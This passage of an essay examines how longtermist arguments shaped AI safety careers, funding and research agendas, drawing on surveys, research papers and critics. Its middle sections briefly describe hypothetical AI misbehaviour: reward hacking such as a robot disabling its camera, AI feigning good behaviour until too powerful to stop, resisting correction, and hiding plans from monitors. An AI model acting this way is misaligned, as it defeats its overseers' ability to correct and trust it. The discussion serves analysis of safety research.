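If 80,000 Hours rejected all four, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If it also stopped counting animals, global health might come first. But if it ignored both future generations and animals and still expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030, AI and pandemics would "plausibly still be our top issues", because they threaten people alive today.

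By its own account, 80,000 Hours would probably rank AI first now even without considering future generations. This is only a guess, like Karnofsky's statements about what he would have done, and it doesn't cover 2016, when most of the staff expected AGI much later. Longtermism could therefore have been necessary for AI to reach the top of the list, even if AI would now stay there without it.

The forecast has since moved slightly later. Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the ranking in January with an introduction that still said AGI might come "as soon as 2030". 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* now says "within the next decade", and a note adds that staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. The strategy stayed the same. This makes sense even for someone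 who counts only people alive today, because most of them will still be alive in 2035.

Concern for the long run still affects which AI problems 80,000 Hours recommends. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added "AI-enabled power grabs" near the top. In these, a small group uses advanced AI to gain extraordinary power and perhaps keep it, for example by training systems with secret loyalties. Anyone who might live under such a regime has reason to worry about it, even without concern for the distant future. The current list also includes the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space, the latter on the grounds that early decisions could affect humanity's "cosmic trajectory". A reader who cared only about people alive today would have little reason to spend a career on space governance.

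### Todd's case in 2026

Todd adapted his article from the fifth chapter of his book, and the chapter also appears in 80,000 Hours' online guide as *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. The article uses future generations to explain why existential risks deserve special attention, but in discussing AI, Todd writes that cutting by 1% the chance of something that could kill everyone is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, "even without considering future generations". This figure treats 1% as a full percentage point and leaves out how many people or dollars it would take to lower the risk that much. Todd concedes that progress is much harder to measure in AI safety than in global health or pandemic prevention, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do.

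Todd suggests that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as valuable as work on the best global health programmes. In a 2016 comparison, the factor between AI and health in poor countries was over a thousand, though the two comparisons are not exactly alike. Todd bases his figure on AI's existential scale and on the fact that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health. If the two problems were equally large and solvable, the difference in investment alone could account for the factor of 100. He estimates that about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control, and that only tens work directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power.

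Todd's online list ranks the loss of control of AI, AI-enabled power grabs and catastrophic pandemics almost level at the top. He does not want everyone to work on the first item, because a great opportunity on a second-tier problem can be better than a mediocre one on a top problem. He also advises people to look for ways to use their existing skills. A good economist, for example, should probably apply economics to AI or pandemics instead of retraining as a biologist.

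Todd's account of Neel Nanda shows how longtermist advice can help someone who doubts longtermism. Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him find several internships. He came to think that AGI was a real danger to people alive today, whatever he thought of longtermism, and that he could do something about it. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and leads its mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out how AI models produce their behaviour.

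Nanda did not need the argument from vast future value, but that argument led 80,000 Hours to AI, and he might not have met those researchers otherwise. Todd chose this story for a book about the value of career advice, so we can't tell how typical it is.

### What surveys of the wider movement found

Surveys of effective altruists include many people who will never work on AI, but they help show how newcomers arrive and what they come to believe. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 17.1% of those who got involved that year first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact, and 16.5% from 80,000 Hours. Another 15.2% first heard of it through podcasts, mostly because of the American host Sam Harris. Among all respondents, 50.7% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved.

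80,000 Hours' own figures are higher. In its 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents named it as the greatest influence on their careers, compared with 7% for the Centre for Effective Altruism. People who found the advice useless are unlikely to fill in such a survey, so the result mostly describes satisfied users.

In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had switched their main cause after joining effective altruism. Of those who switched, 57% had left global poverty, and 54% (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. A year later, Moss and Schmiess found that people who said they were more engaged were more supportive of longtermist causes.

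These results could mean that the community persuades its members. They could also mean that people who prefer global health become less involved, or leave and stop answering surveys. A survey would have to follow the same people for several years, including those who leave, to tell these explanations apart.

*EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, an analysis of a later survey, provides more direct evidence about the argument. Beliefs about the long-term future, low-probability bets with high impact, neutrality about risk, and digital minds tended to go together and predicted support for longtermist causes quite well. These are close to the parts of Bostrom's calculation, so people who support such causes tend to accept its premises. But someone could take a job in AI safety for ordinary reasons and pick up those beliefs from colleagues later.

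Respondents did not fully apply the astronomical-stakes argument when they divided up resources. On average, they gave AI 23.2% and other existential risks 16%, or about 39% together, compared with 29.7% for global health. Highly engaged respondents gave broadly similar answers. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the 2024 survey, reports that at least half of the respondents wanted every cause on the list to receive significant resources. The averages could include a minority who would give everything to AI, but most members do not seem to treat existential risk as overwhelmingly important.

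Cameron Berg surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers separately in 2024. He found that the effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermist causes but expected the rest of the community to be keener. When a critic suggested that he had reached too few highly engaged people, Berg replied that they made up almost all of his sample. His finding conflicts with Moss and Schmiess's result, though differences in respondents and question wording could explain much of the gap. If Berg is right, members may overestimate how many of their colleagues rely on longtermism, perhaps because those who do are more vocal.

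### Open Philanthropy's survey of the field

The most detailed survey of how people came to work on these risks comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder. In autumn 2020, it invited 242 people who did "longtermist priority work" or were interested in doing it, and 217 replied. Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who later proposed recruiting people without using the longtermist argument. The survey took about three hours to complete, and each respondent could take $200 or direct it to a charity.

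Rose explains that "longtermist priority work" meant whatever work Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered a high priority, which in practice was mainly AI, biosecurity and building the community. A researcher concerned only about risks in her own lifetime could have qualified, so the sample can't show what share of people in the field are longtermists.

The survey measured influence in two main ways. It first asked people to list what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and to choose the four most important items. It later showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. Rose gave 1, 3 or 10 points for increasing amounts of help and subtracted the same number for hindrance.

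80,000 Hours did well on every measure, as did the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. No single influence received more than 10% of the points. When Rose counted the most important factors in each person's story and included conversations with particular people, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit, individuals 30% and writings 15%.

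Bostrom's writings mattered more later in people's routes into the field than at the start. Rose found that classes at school or university had introduced only about 4% of respondents to these ideas, and Bostrom's work had introduced fewer. The median respondent first met the ideas at age 20, in about 2015. By then Bostrom had published both *Astronomical Waste* and *Superintelligence*, which is about the danger from AI, so respondents who said his work helped a lot could have meant either. Singer is best known for his work on poverty and animals, so his high score is even weaker evidence that the argument about the far future influenced people.

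Rose reports that 44% of the survey's respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in the community's 2019 survey, and that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Rose also reports that many wished they had found the ideas earlier. On average they thought 16 would have been the best age, often because finding them then would have changed what they studied.

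Open Philanthropy chose the sample with help from advisers, some of whom worked at organisations on the list. It asked the advisers to recommend people they would keep in the field even if it meant losing a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. Open Philanthropy and its advisers then weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career "from a longtermist perspective", so the weighted results partly reflect the funder's own view of whose careers are valuable. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer well.

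The answers also depended on how the questions were asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw it on a list, but only 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. When Rose looked closely at 50 people, about a fifth had named an organisation or text as one of their most important influences and later ranked a different one above it. The survey wasn't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, so respondents who hoped for a grant had some reason to answer favourably about it. Open Philanthropy also funds many of the organisations in the survey, and one grant to 80,000 Hours was worth about $5.6 million.

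Rose acknowledges that the survey consists mainly of success stories. People who read Bostrom and became doctors were not invited, nor were most people who found the ideas repellent. For comparison, respondents could only guess how their lives would otherwise have gone by thinking of siblings or classmates. 80,000 Hours could better test its influence by following applicants it narrowly accepted for one-to-one advice and those it narrowly turned down.

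Even that test would measure the effect of the advice, not of Bostrom's argument. To measure the argument's effect, someone would have to survey people in AI safety and ask whether they would do the same job if future generations didn't count. Judging from Todd's account, Nanda would say yes.

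## Research agendas that depended on the argument and those that did not

Nanda's research would be useful even if future generations didn't count, because anyone who has to live with AI gains from knowing how a model produces its behaviour. A plan for dividing up distant galaxies is hard to defend without caring about the far future, because nobody alive today will see the benefits. Most AI safety research falls between the two.

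### Agendas built around survival

The Singularity Institute's early research was about an intelligence explosion driven by self-improving machines. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that such a machine could wipe out humanity without malice, by using the energy and materials that people need to live, and that it might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They wanted theorists to design "Friendly AI", whose good intentions would survive a million changes to its own code. They also hoped to start research on simulating human brains, modelling the growth of AI and preventing an arms race.

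Their last argument concerned the far future. They wrote that human intelligence, like the first molecule that could copy itself, was important because it came first. The first self-improving AI might likewise shape future civilisations "on a much larger scale than one planet". This is close to Bostrom's argument, but someone who only wanted humanity to survive the century could have supported the same programme.

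Four years later, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out the institute's technical agenda under its new name, MIRI. They chose six topics:

- Realistic world models: how can an agent learn about a world that it is part of?
- Decision theory: how should it compare its options, including the ones it won't take?
- Logical uncertainty: how should it reason about logical facts that it can't fully work out?
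- Vingean reflection: how can it reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself?
- Error tolerance: how can its designers correct their mistakes if it has reason to resist?
- Value learning: how can it learn what people want?

The decision theory question is harder than it sounds. Suppose a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player scores higher by betraying, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both betray. Under standard causal reasoning, the program should treat the copy's choice as fixed and betray it. But the copy will do whatever the program does, so either both cooperate or both betray.

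The stakes shaped the method as well as the topics. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to build an oscillator but instead turned parts of its circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the seemingly relevant features would not have revealed this. An engineer can fix a surprise like that and try again, but a surprise from a superintelligence could be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein therefore considered even extensive testing insufficient and wanted a theory of the problem before anyone built a superintelligence. They left program verification out of their agenda, although they thought it crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it.

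None of this caution depends on there being 10¹⁶ future people, since the danger of killing everyone now alive is reason enough for it. The expected date of superintelligence matters more. Soares and Fallenstein thought the work would help whether superintelligence was ten years away or a hundred, and in a hundred years almost everyone alive in 2014 would be dead. A researcher who expected to wait that long had to care about later generations, though not about astronomically many of them.

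In an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI said it was renaming the paper after "agent foundations" to distinguish this work from a second agenda it would pursue in parallel.

The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's thinking with technology, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers (Sandberg, 2024). By about 2010, the staff had decided that work on enhancement would probably have little impact compared with work on global catastrophic risks and AI. Most of them moved on, even though academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired technical AI safety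 researchers in 2011 and 2012.

This is good evidence that the size of the stakes changed what people worked on. It is weaker evidence that the number of future lives did, because someone who counted only the living could also think AI more important than enhancement. The institute's early topics are also an unreliable guide to its priorities, because it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg admits that they sometimes studied less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

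Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, kept human survival as the goal but considered a wider range of research that might serve it. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Their central concept was "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. They feared that someone would deploy such a system with the wrong goals, perhaps because its makers had not recognised its power. They also described social conditions that could be hazardous, such as a race between developers or people becoming enfeebled as machines took over their work.

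Critch and Krueger assessed 29 research directions, from explaining a model's decisions to managing many systems that serve many people. Managing many systems matters because their owners could end up in a disastrous conflict even if every machine obeyed its owner. Critch and Krueger left out many smaller harms to keep the work focused, and said the omission was not a judgement of how important those harms were.

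Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Computer scientists with very different values can agree that humanity should survive. Critch and Krueger said they were not arguing that existential safety should override other ethical priorities, and they expected researchers to pursue many of the 29 directions for unrelated reasons. Their agenda depends on extinction being possible and very bad, but not on how many people might otherwise live in the future.

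### Accidents, misuse and ordinary engineering

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. Its running example, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells, is a household cleaning robot. Three of the paper's six authors were the friends whose views on AI timelines Karnofsky relied on that year.

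| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it takes longer |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable supervision | Throw away something valuable because its owner can't check every item |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

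Anyone who might buy the robot has a reason to want these problems solved. But Soares and Fallenstein had described a similar failure on a much larger scale, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer stole resources and kidnapped people to experiment on. Both machines pursue the goal they were given in a way nobody wanted.

According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems* turned the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. Critch and Krueger write that researchers tend to explain work relevant to existential safety through smaller problems because these are more concrete. Readers therefore can't infer the motives behind *Concrete Problems* from its cleaning robot example, but the example does show that other researchers could work on the same problems without sharing those motives.

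These problems also occur outside thought experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the definitions with real cases and looked for difficulties that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

Much current research has similarly ordinary uses. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes how a safety evaluation might test whether a language model can produce hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A company or government has reason to want both tests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics study interpretability, malicious use and the quality of benchmarks. Ethics researchers may want an explanation that helps someone challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and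 control the system that made it.

The same experiment can serve both purposes because the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance what the result is worth. If she finds a pattern inside a model that appears when the model is about to mislead someone, a bank could use it to protect its customers, and an AI company could use it to check whether a future system is hiding its plans. The bank would next want the method to work on its current chatbot, while someone worried about extinction would also pay to find out whether it works on much more capable models, because, as Critch and Krueger warn, a technique that fails to carry over could create a false sense of security.

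The value of the far future can also change which project takes priority. Suppose a reliability project would save 1,000 lives soon and cut extinction risk by one in a billion, while a theory project would save nobody soon but cut extinction risk by one in 10 million.

| Lives at stake in an extinction | Reliability project | Theory project |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, counting only people alive today | 1,008 lives | 800 lives |
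| 10¹⁶, counting future people | about 10 million lives | 1 billion lives |

Both projects may be worth funding whether or not future people are counted. Counting them affects only which project is better, so a researcher's choice between the two could depend on it even if the field would exist without it.

### Research that is hard to justify without the long run

Bostrom's argument had its most direct effect on research into how large the future could be. Sandberg writes that *Astronomical Waste* led the Future of Humanity Institute to investigate this question. That work grew into Grand Futures, a programme that used physics and game theory to look for the limits of what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve. According to one related paper, an advanced civilisation might do best to wait an extremely long time before using most of its resources. Nobody alive could benefit from that advice,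 so the main rival explanation for such research is curiosity, which also motivates much of astronomy.

Space governance includes rules about who may claim resources beyond Earth. Governments have near-term reasons to manage satellites and debris, but those reasons don't extend to other star systems. Longtermists are interested in rules that would prevent whoever reaches those systems first from deciding how humanity uses them.

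Research on digital minds asks whether an AI system could have experiences or interests that matter morally. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) discusses both the moral status of machines and how to stop them from harming people. The Future of Humanity Institute later started a programme on digital minds under Robert Long. In Bostrom's estimates, counting simulated minds as people makes the possible population 10¹⁵ times larger. But someone who suspects that today's AI systems can suffer has reason to study them now, however many minds the future might hold.

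Some researchers worry most about "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They think survival is not enough, because a civilisation that survives and spreads through space might create suffering on that scale. Since the scale is part of the definition, this work depends more clearly on long-run value than research on digital minds does.

In draft work, MacAskill estimates suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as heavily as happiness. At a weight of 10, a future would need more than ten years of happiness for every equally intense year of suffering to be better than no future. He still suspects improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks. He expects missed opportunities for happiness to be more common than deliberately created suffering, and notes that many people who focus on s-risks have decided they are "clueless" about how to reduce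 them. Some funders have withdrawn from topics like these.

### Better futures and their arithmetic

In his *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill separates two ways to improve the future. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or a permanent AI takeover. "Flourishing" is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best feasible future, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

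He illustrates the argument with an 80% chance of surviving and a future that is then only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. There are two ways to raise it:

- Make survival certain: 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points.
- Make any surviving future as good as possible: 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points.

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential value, then making that future as good as possible would be worth 36 times as much as removing every risk to survival. Raising its quality from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all those risks. The gap grows as the chance of survival rises or the expected quality of the future falls.

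| Chance of surviving | Quality if we survive | Value of solving flourishing, relative to solving survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggest that a surviving future might be only 10% as good as it could be, partly because its value may be the product of many factors. If a civilisation gets each of ten independent factors 80% right, such as its treatment of animals, digital minds and the resources of space, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. People living in that future might think it wonderful and never realise how much better it could have been.

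A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them. Much therefore depends on whether future people will aim at what is best, or at least bargain with those who do.

The multiplication can also produce the extreme conclusions that troubled critics of Bostrom. With 200 factors each at 80%, the future would be worth about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of its potential. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the essays, notes that hundreds of factors could make work on flourishing, even if extremely unlikely to succeed, astronomically more important than work on survival. It also objects that factors between zero and one can't represent a future that is worse than nothing.

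MacAskill himself concludes more modestly that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark", mainly because nobody knows how to make the far future flourish. His suggestions include preventing a few people from seizing power with AI, slowing the intelligence explosion, giving digital beings appropriate rights and making early agreements about space explicitly temporary. He also wants advanced AI to have good values of its own, not just accept correction from people. This would change the goal of some alignment research, since a perfectly obedient system could help its owner build a mediocre future.

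The number of future people cancels out of the factor of 36, because it affects survival and flourishing equally. But the comparison assumes that the quality of their lives matters to us. If we count only people alive today, extinction could deprive them of decades of life, while a better civilisation in the year 5000 would do nothing for them. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. He also thinks that flourishing is neglected because most people care much more about catastrophes that threaten themselves and their families. For the same reason, few people other than longtermists would pay for research on flourishing.

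### Counting papers and defining the field

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025 to count how much research fell into each topic. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out papers on safety or ethics. A second, more detailed pass removed papers where this was only a side issue and gave each remaining paper one main topic. Silva and Oduro defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and found 2,182 safety papers.

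| Main topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| AI welfare | 1 |

*Selected topics.*

The three largest topics account for 72% of the papers, and all three are obviously useful to companies that sell AI products. The theoretical work that MIRI championed makes up less than 2%. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk together account for only 28 papers, or 1.3%.

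The count still can't show how many researchers had the far future in mind. An interpretability paper written to help catch a scheming AI counts only as interpretability, because each paper has one main topic. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers describe no harm. Safety researchers also publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, which conference proceedings don't include.

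*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review, had similar limits. It searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. It kept 383 of 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a system less accurate. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. A search for "robust" was bound to find many papers about noisy data, and the search ended in November 2023.

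Catastrophic risk was much more visible in the same researchers' 2026 study, which added preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Words for catastrophic risk and attempts to imagine the world after AGI appeared only in the safety papers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded from the 2025 review that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering that protects aircraft and medicines. They worried that defining it by existential risk would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public and turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. They did not want existential risk research to stop.

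Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want a broad field, but they reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. On their definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Such harm includes bias, invasions of privacy and economic harm as well as catastrophe. They think many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, but in practice often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Where the boundary falls influences who works together, which projects get money and whom governments treat as experts.

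The definition of AI safety also affects how important longtermism appears. If the field includes all research on bias and privacy, much of it clearly never needed an argument about future generations. If it includes only work on existential risk, that argument looks much more central, partly because the definition excludes people who do safety work for other reasons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. Two researchers could agree with them and still disagree about whether to study extinction or biased hiring software, if one counts only the 8 billion people alive today and the other counts 10¹⁶ people by including future generations.

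## What outside critics say the argument did

Critics outside effective altruism think counting future people has already misled funders and researchers. They blame the argument from vast future value for the neglect of people suffering now, for lobbying in Washington, for an inward-looking field and for dangerous ties to AI companies. They document some of these links well, but others rest on guesses about what people were thinking.

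### Attention and money for present harms

The philosopher Alice Crary made one of the broadest attacks on longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), writing that it "diverts attention from current misery". She argued that it turned effective altruists away from poverty and factory farming, and led Ord and MacAskill to treat climate change as less urgent than AI because climate change is less likely to kill everyone. She thinks longtermism attracted rich backers because it does not challenge the economic system that made them rich. If she is right, the number of future people may have mattered little to those backers, who could have found another cause that flattered them.

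Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argues that longtermism implies we should ensure that future people exist, even if this harms people alive today. Longtermists accuse Torres of selective quotation. For example, Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next sentence, which suggests viewing both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres and Crary both criticise a passage in Beckstead's dissertation that says saving a life in a rich country may do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country. Crary notes that Beckstead later denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable, in an addition to the text, but says he has not disavowed the reasoning. These disputes help establish what longtermists believe, but not whether anyone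 lost funding.

There is good evidence that the argument diverted money within effective altruism. In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy favoured giving at least half of its capital to long-termist work, partly because of the stakes, and some of that money could otherwise have bought bednets. Crary does not compare spending before and after longtermism became popular. She lists grants such as the $15 million that the FTX Future Fund committed to Longview, but a list of recipients can't show who would have received the money instead.

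There is less evidence that warnings about extinction took money from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, a few months after a series of such warnings, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Both grants were worth more per year than Ford's previous grants to the same groups. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI summit in November fits the critics' account better, since three of its four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk.

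Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, the existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

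Reading five headlines is very different from working in a legislature where the same warnings circulate for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at wider evidence and judged the distraction claims "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown.

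The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a more modest complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says that it takes long-term risks seriously but that AGI and superintelligence get "outsized attention" when existing models already need urgent governance. This could be true even if concern about immediate harms has also grown.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres also blame longtermism for helping to motivate the race to build AGI. They group it with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism under the acronym TESCREAL. The first four concern enhancing humans, creating new kinds of minds and settling space. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their paper, says the framework behind much of the race has its roots in the twentieth-century eugenics tradition. It also says the movement to build AGI uses the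 language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions about the future, but objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Brennan points to Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who both expect AI to shape the future and think that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen wants to speed it up and thinks that delay will cause deaths. Their shared beliefs can't explain this disagreement.

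Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and those who don't expect this worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it", Brennan writes. That goes too far, because if someone thinks the risk from AI is low, whether they prefer AI safety to bednets can depend on whether they count future generations. Brennan also points out that longtermism could make climate change more important. Ord gives climate change a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, which matters much more to someone who counts all future generations.

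### Fellows in Washington

In 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation into Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. It centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

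| Recipient | Open Philanthropy funding | Purpose or role |
|---|---|---|
| First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | Salaries in government and think tanks |
| RAND | $15.5 million in 2023 | Research on AI risks and biosecurity |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $97 million from 2019 to 2021 | Technology policy research |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in 2022 | Organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk |

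*Selected funding in Politico's investigation.*

The Georgetown centre received about 80% of the roughly $121 million in the table. Its experts have testified to Congress about existential risk, though a spokesperson said some of its researchers also stress AI's real-world harms.

Politico also found an attempt to influence legislation. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a proposal to license advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said he made that request because the document was not final, and that funders could not influence RAND's analysis.

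The critics in the article feared that the network would crowd out rules on bias and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might give AI only "one shot" before losing interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in letting a funder with ties to AI companies pay people who might draft AI laws.

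Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it funded many people who didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found a 2022 document saying the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

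The Senate offices that replied played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's office said the senator decided his own policy, and Young's said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Offices have reason to say this, but Politico did not identify a vote or a bill clause that would have been different without a fellow. Supporters and critics agreed that the network grew largely because Washington lacked staff with technical expertise.

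It is unclear whether the network carried Bostrom's argument into government. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A senator can fear engineered diseases or uncontrollable machines without thinking about people who might live in a million years. Longtermism may have helped motivate the funder, but the fellows and experts could persuade politicians by describing dangers to their own voters.

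### A field that funds itself

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk became foundational to AI safety. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In their example, a computer science student joins a reading group, discusses *Superintelligence* online and takes a job building language models. She later realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping how companies and governments think about AI.

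One study examines four activities that hold the AI safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. These can overlap, as when the FTX Future Fund offered to pay people who changed its AI forecasts. The fund invited outsiders to disagree, but it chose the questions. The study explains how the community passes on its beliefs and stays together, but it doesn't show how many members would leave if they stopped believing in the importance of the far future.

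Some of this insularity has a practical explanation. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the community formed before universities offered relevant degrees or other credentials. Funders had to back people without the usual signs of expertise, and they paid for forums that published research without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

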